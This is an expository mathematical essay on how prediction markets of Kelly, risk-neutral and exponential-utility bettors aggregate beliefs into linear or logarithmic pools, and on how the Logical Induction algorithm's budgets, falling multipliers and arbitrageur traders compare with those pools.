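A bettor who cares only about expected profit, and not at all about risk, puts its whole wealth on "yes" when the price is below its belief and on "no" when the price is above it. A "no" share costs 1 − p and pays a dollar if the sentence is false. If A is the total wealth on "yes" and B the total on "no", the bettors buy A ÷ p "yes" shares and B ÷ (1 − p) "no" shares. These numbers have to match, so

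p = A ÷ (A + B).

The optimist and the pessimist each have a dollar and bet on opposite sides, so the price is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the optimist's belief were 0.51 or 0.999, because beliefs affect the price only by determining which side each bettor takes. If the pessimist's belief rose to 0.6, the price would rise to 0.6. At that price, the pessimist is indifferent between the two sides and bets just enough on "no" to balance the optimist's bet.

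In general, the price is the number p for which the bettors with beliefs above p hold a fraction p of the wealth. Sethi and Vaughan (2016), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, credit this result to Charles Manski and note that such a price can be far from the average belief. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, give an example of five equally rich bettors whose beliefs are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. When they stake everything, the price is 0.4, but Kelly bettors with the same beliefs set a price of 0.52. Three of the five think the sentence is probably false, so the price of 0.4 agrees with a majority vote and the price of 0.52 does not. The paper proves that the price always agrees with the majority when bettors who stake everything have equal wealth.

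A linear pool can produce the same price if its members are strategic. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) considers two people who report probabilities to an equally weighted linear pool. The group then invests money according to the result, and each person wants the investment to suit their own true belief, so both exaggerate. The pooled probability ends up as the median of their two true beliefs and 1/2. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4, they report 1 and 0, and the pool gives 0.5. The paper proves that, for any number of people and answers, this game leads to the same probabilities as a betting pool whose members are equally rich and don't mind risk.

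Airiau and colleagues also try to obtain logarithmic pooling from Kelly bettors by taxing their winnings. As the tax becomes extreme, each bettor's stake shrinks towards zero but stays proportional to the gap between the bettor's log-odds and the log-odds of the price. They conclude that the log-odds of the price tend to the average of the bettors' log-odds, as in the logarithmic pool.

The last step of this proof appears to contain a mistake. The stakes are amounts of money, but the market has to balance numbers of shares, and a dollar buys more shares on the cheaper side. Equal stakes buy equal numbers of shares only at a price of 0.5. Solving the paper's balance condition for beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4 gives a price of about 0.63, not 0.71. The paper's main theorem still holds, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 the price falls on.

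### From the linear pool towards the logarithmic pool

Economists often describe bettors by their *relative risk aversion*, a number ρ. For a bettor with constant relative risk aversion, the fraction of wealth it stakes depends on its belief and the price but not on how rich it is. It values final wealth W at W^(1−ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ). When ρ is 0 it doesn't mind risk, and as ρ approaches 1 it becomes a Kelly bettor. Solving for its order gives

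x = w(r − 1) ÷ (1 − p + rp), where r = (odds of q ÷ odds of p)^(1/ρ).

Here r is the bettor's final wealth if the sentence is true divided by its final wealth if it is false. Setting net demand to zero for the optimist and the pessimist, with 1 dollar each, gives these prices:

| Relative risk aversion ρ | Price for beliefs 0.9 and 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0 (stakes everything) | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.604 |
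| 1 (Kelly) | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.696 |
| 10 | 0.703 |
| towards infinity | 0.710 |

When ρ is large, r is close to 1 and the order is approximately (w ÷ ρ) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p). This is the order of an exponential trader with risk tolerance w ÷ ρ, so very cautious bettors of this kind set a price close to the wealth-weighted logarithmic pool. As ρ rises, the orders shrink towards zero, but the pool stays at 0.71 because it depends on how risk aversion differs between bettors, not on how high it is.

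The price between the two ends is also a kind of average. The price of "yes" is proportional to (c₁q₁^(1/ρ) + … + cₙqₙ^(1/ρ))^ρ, and the price of "no" has the same form with 1 − q in place of q. When ρ is 1, each c is the bettor's wealth. Otherwise, each c also depends on the price, so the weights can't be fixed in advance.

Millin, Geras and Storkey (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, use bettors of this type to combine the outputs of machine learning classifiers. They show that the bettors can reproduce and extend α-mixtures, a family of averages that includes the linear and logarithmic pools. They report that groups with varied risk aversion did better than groups in which every bettor had logarithmic utility.

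### Markets run by a scoring rule

In all these markets the traders place their orders at the same time. In many real prediction markets, an automated market maker always quotes a price, and traders move it one at a time. The most common design is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ gains b ln(p′ ÷ p) if the sentence turns out true and b ln((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p)) if it turns out false. The market maker chooses b. A larger b makes the price harder to move and increases the amount the market maker could lose.

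A risk-neutral trader does best by moving the price all the way to its own belief, so the price depends only on the last trader and the market doesn't combine beliefs. Chakraborty and Das (NeurIPS 2015) show that a risk-averse trader who visits once moves the price only part of the way, to a point strictly between the old price and the trader's belief. They prove that the resulting price is always an opinion pool, in a weak sense, of the starting price and the beliefs of everyone who has traded so far. This means that the price equals the inputs when they all agree, stays within their range, and moves in the same direction as any one input that changes.

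The new price is a logarithmic pool of the old price and the trader's belief if and only if the trader has exponential utility. The trader's belief has weight T ÷ (T + b), where T is the trader's risk tolerance.

Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and both traders have a risk tolerance equal to b, so that each moves the log-odds halfway to its own. If the optimist goes first, the price rises to 0.75 and the pessimist then brings it down to about 0.59. If the pessimist goes first, the price falls to 0.45 and the optimist then raises it to 0.73. Neither order gives 0.71, because the last trader has a weight of 1/2 and the first trader and the starting price have 1/4 each.

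The new price is a linear pool if and only if the trader's utility is ln(exp((c + B) ÷ b) − 1), where c is the trader's gain and B its budget. This utility depends on the market maker's b and differs from the Kelly bettor's logarithmic utility. Chakraborty and Das call the result "somewhat surprising", since logarithmic utility gives a linear pool when everyone trades at a single price. They find that Kelly bettors give roughly a linear pool if their budgets are small compared with b.

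Sethi and Vaughan let traders return as often as they like and prove that the price converges. The final price still depends on who trades first, but only slightly in their simulations. In one example with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.9, it is either 0.59 or 0.58. With five Kelly bettors, the final price differed on average by less than 0.01 from a linear pool weighted by budgets. This pool counts the starting price as one more belief, with the market maker's maximum loss as its budget. When they varied ρ from 0 to 10, the approximation worked best for values between 1 and 2. When the average belief was near 0 or 1, the price tended to be more extreme than the average.

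Hu and Storkey (2014), in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, set up a market to match a logarithmic pool and find that a market maker of this kind also pulls the price towards its starting point. But LIA has no starting price or queue of traders. MarketMaker uses the combined order for all prices at once, so the pools from earlier in this section are the closer comparison.

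### Why Kelly betting gives an arithmetic average

Kelly bettors can produce an arithmetic pool even though each maximises a geometric average. The geometric average is of a bettor's own wealth across possible outcomes, while the arithmetic average is of beliefs across bettors.

A Kelly bettor's order is equivalent to spending all its wealth w, with qw dollars on "yes" and (1 − q)w dollars on "no". If it spends A dollars on "yes" and B dollars on "no", the expected logarithm of its wealth is q ln A + (1 − q) ln B, plus a constant that depends on the price. For a fixed total A + B, this is largest when A and B are in the ratio q to 1 − q. The optimist puts 90 cents on "yes" and 10 cents on "no". At a price of 0.65, this buys 1.385 "yes" shares and 0.286 "no" shares. A "yes" share and a "no" share together are always worth a dollar, so this is the same as holding 1.10 "yes" shares and 29 cents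 in cash.

The pessimist puts 40 cents on "yes", so the two have $1.30 of their $2 on "yes", which is 65%. Kelly bettors spend money in proportion to their probabilities, so adding up their money adds up their probabilities. Exponential traders hold shares in proportion to their log-odds, so adding up their shares adds up their log-odds.

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, later made a broader case for this sort of betting in his essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022). He uses the series title as a name for techniques that maximise geometric averages, including Kelly betting. In one of the essays, *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, he imagines that each possible outcome owns a share of the bettor's wealth equal to its probability. If someone with 100 dollars thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, the "heads" version of them bets 60 dollars on heads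 and the "tails" version bets 40 on tails. At even odds the bets partly cancel, leaving a 20-dollar bet on heads, which is the Kelly amount.

His main argument is that the net bet then doesn't depend on whether a group is counted as one bettor or several. A friend called Kelly also has 100 dollars and gives tails 90%, so she bets 80 dollars on tails. Together the two bet a net 60 dollars on tails. Marge has 200 dollars and gives tails 65%, the average of their beliefs, so she also bets 60 dollars on tails. If all three instead put everything on the likelier side, Marge would bet 200 dollars on tails and the other two would cancel out. Whoever defines the groups could then change the result, as with gerrymandering.

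This is a good argument against staking everything, but it doesn't single out Kelly betting. Two exponential traders also merge into one, whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs and whose belief is their logarithmic pool. The simple traders who order s(q − p) shares merge as well. Kelly bettors differ from both in that gains and losses shift wealth between them according to Bayes' rule.

Garrabrant's geometric rationality leads to linear pooling of beliefs, despite its name. Another essay, *The Least Controversial Application of Geometric Rationality*, asks what someone should believe if they give weights to several hypotheses, each a probability distribution. It recommends the beliefs that maximise the geometric average of the probability given to the true world, with the world drawn from one of the hypotheses. These beliefs are the ordinary weighted average of the hypotheses, the linear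 pool. A reader in the comments wanted a distribution that gives a world high probability only if all the hypotheses do, and proposed a formula that another reader identified as the logarithmic pool.

### Two ways to measure distance from the group

The two formulas in that discussion differ only in the direction in which they measure distance. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of Q from P is

KL(P, Q) = the sum over all answers of P(s) × ln(P(s) ÷ Q(s)).

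The KL divergence KL(P, Q) measures how much worse, on average, Q does than P at predicting outcomes drawn from P, when each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) can differ. The linear pool is the distribution C that minimizes the weighted sum of KL(Pᵢ, C), where Pᵢ is member i's distribution. The logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted sum of KL(C, Pᵢ). *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes proofs of both results.

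The linear pool therefore minimizes the weighted average of the extra surprise expected from using C when each member in turn is assumed right. If any member with positive weight gives an answer some probability, the pool must too, because otherwise KL(Pᵢ, C) would be infinite. The logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted average of the extra surprise expected from using each member's probabilities when the pool is assumed right. This produces the veto, because if a member with positive weight gives an answer probability 0, KL(C, Pᵢ) is infinite unless the pool also gives it 0.

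For beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4, the linear pool gives 0.65 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.71. The linear pool minimizes the average of KL(Pᵢ, C), which is 0.148 at 0.65 and 0.157 at 0.71. The logarithmic pool minimizes the average of KL(C, Pᵢ), which is 0.177 at 0.65 and 0.168 at 0.71. The differences are small, and neither measure shows that one pool is more accurate. Someone who thinks that one of the members is right, but doesn't know which, has a reason to prefer the linear pool.

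### Which of these traders LIA allows

No published work seems to apply these betting formulas to LIA, but LIA's limits on the operations in an order determine which formulas it allows. The simple order s(q − p) needs only addition and multiplication, so LIA allows it without approximation if s and q are rational. LIA doesn't allow the Kelly order as written, because it divides by p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4, and LIA forbids dividing by anything less than 1. A trader can instead divide by the larger of p(1 − p) and a small floor such as 0.01. LIA allows this because dividing by the larger of 0.01 and y equals multiplying by 100 and then dividing by the larger of 1 and 100y. The result matches the Kelly order exactly at prices between about 1 cent and 99 cents. If every trader uses the same floor, the denominators still cancel, and the price is exactly the linear pool weighted by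 w.

The exponential trader can't place its exact order in LIA, because an order must be continuous for all prices from 0 to 1, and log-odds go to infinity as the price approaches either end. Even with a floor, the order can't be exact, because the allowed operations only produce formulas made of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of polynomials, and a logarithm can't be written that way. A trader can still approximate the curve with short straight lines, and can use more of them each day. If the total error in log-odds is at most 0.01, the price is within a quarter of a cent of the logarithmic pool.

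Two traders can produce the logarithmic pool without using logarithms if each orders (q − p) ÷ (q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p) shares, where q is the trader's belief and p is the price. The rules allow this order when q is rational and strictly between 0 and 1. The two orders are always equal and opposite at the logarithmic pool, for example 0.57 shares each way for beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4. This fails with a third trader, since beliefs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give a price of about 0.81 but have a logarithmic pool of 0.79. Even with two traders, the logarithmic pool of 0.9 and 0.4 is irrational, so MarketMaker could only return a price close to it.

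The continuity condition rules out a bettor who stakes everything, because such a bettor switches abruptly from buying to selling when the price crosses its belief. A trader can approximate this bettor by switching continuously within a cent of its belief. For the optimist and the pessimist, 0.5 is well outside both of these ranges, so the price would still be exactly 0.5.

LIA also changes the orders it receives. TradingFirm's fixed multipliers have the same effect as changing s, w or 1/a, so they become part of each trader's weight. The simple traders' price drops from 0.65 to 0.57 if the optimist's multiplier is half the pessimist's, and rises to 0.73 if the pessimist's is half the optimist's. Two identical traders can therefore have different weights just because they are at different places on the list.

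Budgets can change the kind of pool as well as its weights. Suppose the two traders are exponential with a = 1, equal multipliers and a budget of 1 dollar each, and the optimist holds 0.999. Without budgets, the price would be 0.96 and the optimist would spend about 3.50 dollars. Once TradingFirm trims the optimist's order to 1 dollar, the price is only about 0.73. At that price the optimist stakes its whole budget regardless of exactly how confident it is, while the pessimist still bets according to its log-odds.

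LIA's list contains every polynomial-time trader, including simple traders, Kelly bettors with a floor, close approximations to exponential traders, and bettors who stake nearly everything. Each kind appears with every rational belief and at many scales. They all trade in the same market, so no single pooling rule describes its prices. This is true even with two traders. If the optimist is a Kelly bettor with 1 dollar and the pessimist is an exponential trader with a = 1, the price is about 0.66. If they swap betting rules but keep their beliefs, the price is about 0.69. A formula that used only their beliefs and one fixed weight for each could match one of these prices but not both.

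## How past profits change a trader's influence

The price in a market of Kelly bettors is the linear pool of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so every payout changes the weights for the next question. LIA, by contrast, multiplies each trader's orders by a factor that can fall but never rise, however much the trader earns.

### Wealth in a Kelly market follows Bayes' rule

A Kelly bettor with wealth w and belief q in effect puts qw dollars on "yes" and (1 − q)w dollars on "no". At a price of p, the "yes" money buys qw ÷ p shares. If the sentence is true, these pay a dollar each and the "no" shares pay nothing, so the bettor ends up with qw ÷ p dollars. If the sentence is false, the bettor ends up with (1 − q)w ÷ (1 − p). Either way, its wealth changes by the factor

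(its probability for what happened) ÷ (the market's probability for what happened).

The optimist (0.9) and the pessimist (0.4) start with a dollar each, and the price is 0.65. If the sentence is true, the optimist has about $1.38 and the pessimist about 62 cents, which are 9/13 and 4/13 of the total. If they again assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to a second sentence, its price is (9 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 13, or about 0.746. If the first sentence is false, the optimist has about 29 cents left and the second sentence's price is about 0.47.

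Beygelzimer and colleagues show that bettors' shares of the total wealth change according to Bayes' rule. Suppose someone treats each bettor's share as the prior probability that this bettor has the right forecasts. To update on an outcome, they multiply each share by the probability that the bettor gave to that outcome, then divide by the sum of these products. For a true sentence, that sum is the price, so the updated probabilities are the wealth shares after the bettors settle their bets, and nobody in the market has to calculate them.

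The price cancels out of the ratio between two Kelly bettors' wealth, so the ratio doesn't depend on who else is trading. Each true sentence multiplies the optimist's wealth relative to the pessimist's by 9/4, and each false one divides it by 6. One false sentence therefore outweighs two true ones, in any order.

Profits don't change the influence of traders with exponential utility, because their orders don't depend on wealth. If the optimist and the pessimist both have exponential utility with a = 1, they trade about 1.30 shares at 71 cents. Each true sentence moves 38 cents from the pessimist to the optimist, but the next price is still 71 cents. After ten true sentences in a row, the pessimist has lost $3.77, so it must be trading on credit if it started with a dollar. Pennock and Wellman interpret low risk aversion as confidence in one's own beliefs. In their market, the weights reflect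 the traders' initial confidence and don't change with experience.

### Why moving weights repair the linear pool

A linear pool with fixed weights is not externally Bayesian, but Raiffa's rule for changing the weights repairs it. To see where the rule comes from, condition the pooled distribution on some evidence E. The result for a sentence X is

(w₁P₁(X and E) + … + wₙPₙ(X and E)) ÷ p,

where p = w₁P₁(E) + … + wₙPₙ(E) is the pooled probability of E. Since Pᵢ(X and E) is Pᵢ(E) times the probability that member i gives X after learning E, this is a linear pool of the members' updated beliefs. But the weight of member i is now wᵢPᵢ(E) ÷ p instead of wᵢ.

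The new weight equals member i's share of the wealth after a Kelly market on E has paid out. In the earlier example, the members gave E probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If they start with a dollar each, they end up with $1.60 and $0.40. X then trades at 0.80, which matches the result of pooling first.

This requires the members to bet on E before they learn it. If they learn E without having had a chance to trade on it, both still have a dollar and X opens at 0.65.

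Exponential traders need no such adjustment, and X trades at 0.71 whether or not they bet on E first. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 would make the logarithmic pool give 0.84, which doesn't match the market price.

### The price keeps up with the best bettor

Bayesian updating gives the Kelly market a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the outcomes come about. Suppose that on every question each forecaster receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.9 for a true sentence costs 0.105, and a forecast of 0.4 costs 0.916. Let L be the market price's total penalty, Lᵢ the total for bettor i, and wᵢ that bettor's share of the wealth at the start. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that

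L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1 ÷ wᵢ)

for every bettor and every sequence of outcomes. They note that the result is well known in learning theory.

On each question, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by its probability for the outcome divided by the market's. The logarithm of this factor is the market's penalty minus the bettor's. A bettor who starts with a share wᵢ of the wealth therefore has a share of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ) after any number of questions. Bets only move money between bettors, so no share can exceed 1. Taking logarithms of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ) ≤ 1 gives the bound.

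With two equally rich bettors, the price's total log score can never fall more than ln 2, or 0.69, behind that of the better one. With a hundred equally rich bettors, the limit is 4.6, and for a bettor who starts with a millionth of the wealth, it is 13.8. These limits cover all the questions together, so the limit on the average gap per question shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows.

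The price set by exponential traders can fall behind the optimist without limit. If every sentence turns out true, it falls behind by 0.237 per question, so after ten questions it is 2.37 behind, while the Kelly price is at most 0.69 behind.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth. Each bettor had a fixed belief, drawn at random between 0 and 1, about the probability of an event that had a 50% chance of happening in each round. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far. Because the beliefs were fixed, the price moved only when wealth shifted between bettors. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near 2/3. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched what Bayes' rule gives for those 15 rounds if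 every frequency is considered equally likely at the start.

In another run of the simulation, bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price kept fluctuating. The price matched a frequency of past outcomes that gives less weight to older rounds, with a hand-tuned discount of 4% per round. At that rate, a result from 17 rounds ago counts about half as much as the latest one.

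### How LIA limits a trader's losses

LIA doesn't keep a record of each trader's wealth. It has a subroutine called Budgeter, which takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and makes sure that the trader never loses more than b in any plausible world. Each day Budgeter applies two rules:

- If the trader's own orders up to some earlier day would have lost b dollars or more in a world that was plausible on that day, today's order is cancelled.
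- Otherwise, Budgeter works out a factor for each world that is plausible today and multiplies the whole order by the smallest one. The factor is 1 if the trader can cover its loss from today's order in that world. If not, it is the money left divided by the loss. The money left is b plus whatever the trader's earlier orders have gained or lost in that world.

Suppose a trader has a budget of 1 dollar and has already bought one share of φ for 60 cents. Today it wants four shares of another sentence, ψ, at 50 cents each, which would lose 2 dollars if ψ is false. If nothing has been proven about φ or ψ, each could be true or false, which gives four cases.

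| Plausible world | Money left | Loss from today's order | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ false, ψ false | $0.40 | $2.00 | 0.20 |
| φ true, ψ false | $1.40 | $2.00 | 0.70 |
| φ false, ψ true | $0.40 | none | 1 |
| φ true, ψ true | $1.40 | none | 1 |

The smallest factor is one fifth, so the trader gets 0.8 shares of ψ for 40 cents, and the most it can lose is its budget. Budgeter scales every part of an order by the same factor, so an order that hedges one sentence with another stays hedged. An order of any size goes through in full if it can't lose money in any plausible world.

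Because the loss depends on today's price, Budgeter produces a formula that gives the trimmed order at any price. This formula is still continuous, so MarketMaker can use it in its search.

The rule about earlier days uses the trader's original orders, not the trimmed ones. In the example, the original orders would lose $2.60 if φ and ψ are both false, which is more than the budget. So from the next day on, Budgeter cancels everything this trader orders under this budget, even if φ and ψ both turn out to be true. This means that, for any one budget, Budgeter can trim a trader's orders on only one day before it cancels all later ones.

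A trader can bet its winnings only to the extent that it has them in every plausible world. Suppose a trader buys a share of φ at 60 cents and the price rises to 95. The share is still worthless in a world where φ is false, so the rise gives the trader no extra money to bet with in that world. Selling the share at 95 cents gives the trader a profit of 35 cents in every world. If it keeps the share and φ is proved, it has a profit of 40 cents in every world that is still plausible. A proof of "φ or ψ" can also guarantee a profit to a trader who holds shares of both sentences, as in the earlier example.

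### Multipliers that only fall

No single budget suits every trader, because a strategy that eventually makes unlimited profits may first have to risk 5 dollars or 5,000. TradingFirm therefore runs a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget. If a copy of trader k has budget b, TradingFirm multiplies its orders by 2^(−k−b), so the multipliers for all of trader k's copies add up to 2^(−k). For the first trader, the multipliers are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. There are infinitely many copies, but above a certain budget, all copies of the same trader place the same order before multiplication, so TradingFirm can add up their orders exactly.

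These multipliers also limit losses. The copy of trader k with budget b can lose at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, so trader k's copies together can lose at most 2^(1−k) dollars. This limit is 1 dollar for the first trader and 50 cents for the second, and all the traders together can lose at most 2 dollars.

The 2016 paper doesn't say how a trader's combined multiplier changes over time, but the definitions determine it. Let M be the largest loss that the trader's own orders have ever shown, in any world that was plausible at the time. Budgeter has stopped every copy with a budget of M or less. The other copies still trade, and their multipliers add up to

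2^(−k−m), where m is M rounded down to a whole number.

The combined multiplier therefore halves each time the trader's worst loss passes another whole dollar. A trader has its full multiplier of 2^(−k) while its worst loss is below $1, half of that at $1.50, and about a thousandth at $10. On a day when an order would push the worst loss past another dollar, Budgeter scales down some copies' orders, and the multiplier falls between its old and new values. In the example with φ and ψ, the copy with a budget of $1 gets 20% of its order, the copy with $2 gets 70%, and the rest get all of it. Together they trade at 52.5% of the full multiplier that day and 25% from then on.

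M is the worst loss ever shown, so it never falls. If the deductive process later proves both φ and ψ, the trader's own orders will have earned $2.40, but its multiplier will stay at a quarter of what it was. A Kelly bettor who won the same bets would have more influence than before.

A trader can lose nearly all its influence even if every bet it makes pays off. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares at 50 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. When it buys the 100 shares, it has spent 50 dollars and earned only 1 dollar in earlier profit, so M is 49 and its multiplier has halved 49 times. When it buys the 1,000 shares, M reaches 489. The 2016 paper uses a similar trader to explain why a strategy must limit its own risks to exploit the market.

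For LIA, it doesn't matter how small a multiplier gets, as long as it never reaches zero. The trader that buys a share of "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents has a worst loss of $49.50, so its copies with budgets of $50 or more keep trading. If this trader is first on the list, then after the proof these copies together earn 50 cents a day times 2^(−50), and another dollar of profit would take about six trillion years. But their profit would still grow without limit if the price stayed at 50 cents, and MarketMaker's prices prevent unlimited profit.

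### How a trader in LIA can gain influence

Since the multiplier can't rise, a trader gains influence only if its strategy places larger orders after it wins. A trader that buys one share a day still buys one share on day 1,001, even if it has won a thousand times in a row. Its past profits would let each copy bet much more without being trimmed, but the copies bet only what the strategy orders.

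A Kelly bettor's strategy does use its profits. Suppose a trader in LIA starts with an imaginary dollar, calculates its wealth from past prices and settled bets, and sizes its orders accordingly. It never risks its whole dollar, so its worst loss stays below 1 dollar and it always has its full multiplier. If LIA's list contained only bettors like this, and every sentence were settled before the next day's trading, the price would be a linear pool with weights of 2^(−k) times wealth, to within MarketMaker's small allowance. The weights would then follow Bayes' rule, with 2^(−k) as the prior probability. The Bayesian updating would come from the traders' strategies, and LIA would add only the starting weights.

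A trader that wants to keep its full multiplier has to treat money staked on an unproven sentence as lost until the sentence is proved, which may never happen.

### Is wealth a degree of truth?

Some people who see logical induction as a model of scientific reasoning have suggested that a trader's wealth is something like a degree of truth. On this view, traders are like scientific theories. They gain credit by making surprising predictions in advance, and several can succeed at once because they deal with different subjects. A trader that joins late gets no credit for earlier evidence. Scientists similarly prefer predictions to explanations after the fact, although they do give old evidence some weight.

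Wealth is a flawed measure of how right a trader is, as supporters of using it that way have acknowledged, because traders compete for limited wealth while any number of them can be right. If the optimist's dollar is split equally among ten bettors with the same belief, each has a tenth of the wealth but is exactly as right as the optimist was. One could add up the wealth of similar traders, but then somebody has to decide which traders are similar, and the groups still compete for wealth.

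A Kelly bettor must also disagree with the market price to gain wealth. If it always adopts the price, its wealth never changes, however accurate the market is. A bettor who disagrees grows richer if its forecasts are even slightly better than the price on average. Wealth in a Kelly market therefore measures how much better a bettor's forecasts have been than the market's, and does not directly measure whether the bettor's model of the world is true.

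Critics of the idea also object that LIA allocates budgets arbitrarily. The proof that LIA works allows any computable ordering of the traders, and a trader's position in that ordering fixes its starting multiplier. Every day, LIA also calculates the trades of every trader listed so far, and it never drops one for doing badly. The objection seems right about LIA, and the falling multipliers strengthen it. The nearest thing to wealth in LIA is a trader's net worth, which can be large in one plausible world and negative in another, and TradingFirm does not use it to reward traders.

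In a related theory, wealth does affect influence. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns which hypotheses to follow. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects only if it has tested the hypothesis and the rewards have fallen short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

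An agent can meet these conditions by auctioning off each decision. Each hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1 and looks random, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 pays 0.9 each time it wins the auction and gets back 0.5 on average. It loses about 0.4 per win, so if it starts with a wealth of 2, it is nearly broke after four or five wins. The agent doesn't need to run hypotheses that have no money, whereas LIA runs every trader. Small allowances let a broke hypothesis eventually bid again.

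### Whether accurate traders end up with the money

Wealth can be evidence about the truth only if accurate traders tend to get richer. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that markets work this way, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley later studied when they do. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* explains their result with two traders who have logarithmic utility and hold fixed beliefs about a random quantity. Each trader's share of the wealth equals the probability that a Bayesian would give to that trader's model. In the long run, all the wealth goes to the trader whose beliefs have the smaller KL divergence from the truth. If the divergences are equal, wealth swings back and forth between the traders forever.

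The lecture also simulates 10,000 markets for 100 periods each. When one trader's model was correct, that trader ended up with practically all the wealth. When a coin toss picked which of the two models produced each period's outcome, the trader whose model was closer to the mixture ended with 92% of the wealth on average.

If neither trader is right, the price settles on the probability of the one who is less wrong, which can be worse than the starting price. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist bet on a long series of unrelated sentences, 60% of which are true. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.31 for the optimist and 0.08 for the pessimist, so the pessimist eventually wins all the money and the price falls to 0.40. The first price, 0.65, was much closer to 0.60. Even the exponential traders' price, which stays at 0.71, would be more accurate in the long run. This doesn't contradict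 the bound on L, which guarantees only that the price will do about as well as the best trader.

The economists' general theorems cover many kinds of trader besides Kelly bettors, but they assume that all traders save at the same rate, because otherwise a thrifty trader can outlast a more accurate one. They also assume that the value a trader places on an extra dollar grows without limit as the trader's wealth approaches zero. This isn't true of traders with exponential utility, which is why the exponential pessimist can keep losing money without losing influence.

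Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, show how a market's probabilities can be more accurate than those of its best trader. In their main example, two traders with opposite biases give an event probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 when the truth is 0.5. If both are dogmatic, meaning that they ignore the market, the trader at 0.4 ends up with all the wealth and the market's probability is no more accurate than that trader's. But suppose each trader's working belief is 80% the market's probability and 20% its own. If the trader at 0.4 had nearly all the wealth, the market's probability would be about 0.4 and the other trader's working belief would be 0.46. That is closer to the truth, so the other trader would start winning money back. Likewise, the trader at 0.4 gains wealth when the market's probability is near 0.7. Neither trader ends up with all the wealth,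 and the market's probability is closer to the truth on average than either trader's own view.

The less weight the traders give to their own views, the closer the market's probability gets to the truth. With a weight of 0.1%, the market's probability in the simulation stayed within a narrow range around 0.5. Dindo and Massari prove that the error vanishes in the limit, provided that the truth lies between the views of the traders who rely on the market. Relying on the market can't help if all the traders are biased in the same direction, and at least one trader has to take the market's probability into account.

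Fractional Kelly bettors bet as if their beliefs were a mix of their own estimate and the market price. This caution made the price less stable in the simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, where some of the 100 bettors were almost exactly right. Caution helps when nobody is right, because it keeps all the money from going to the least wrong trader.

*Rationality and Asset Prices under Belief Heterogeneity* (Giachini, 2018) reviews work on prediction markets with fractional Kelly bettors. In some simulations the average price matched the true probability, but Giachini and Giulio Bottazzi proved that in other cases, which are not rare, the expected price can be far from the truth. Giachini's own model compares traders who maximise expected utility with traders who save a fixed fraction of their wealth and divide it among assets in proportion to the payouts they expect. Both groups have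 the same mistaken beliefs, and the fixed rule isn't optimal given those beliefs. Even so, the rule-followers' long-run prices are at least as accurate as the maximisers', and in some cases more accurate.

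## Traders that hold no probability distribution

LIA accepts any rule that turns prices into orders as a trader, whereas a pool needs a probability distribution from every member. The last two sections gave each trader a probability to bet on, which made traders resemble pool members, but several of the most important traders in the theory have no probability of their own.

### Trading without an opinion

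One example is the trader from earlier that buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the more expensive one. If φ costs p and "not not φ" costs r, it orders r − p shares of φ and p − r shares of "not not φ". Neither formula includes the trader's own probability for φ. Its profit depends only on the gap between the prices, so for the same gap it earns as much on Goldbach's conjecture as on 1+1=3, and it doesn't use the meaning of either sentence. A trader that profits from a mismatch between prices is called an *arbitrageur*.

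Garrabrant and colleagues use several kinds of arbitrageur. If φ and "not φ" together cost well under a dollar, a trader can profit by buying both, since exactly one of them is true and so worth a dollar. If the deductive process has published that φ and ψ are not both true, "φ or ψ" should cost as much as φ and ψ together. With φ and ψ at 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" at 70, a trader can sell "φ or ψ", buy the other two and keep 10 cents in every plausible world. Traders like these make a logical inductor's prices coherent in the limit.

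Another arbitrageur trades a single sentence across days. It might start buying when the price falls below 45 cents, hold a full share by 40, start selling above 55 and have sold everything by 60. Each complete swing of the price would earn it at least 10 cents, and it could never be more than 50 cents down. It is betting only that the price will keep swinging, so the sentence may be true, false or undecidable. The paper uses this trader to prove that the prices of a logical inductor converge.

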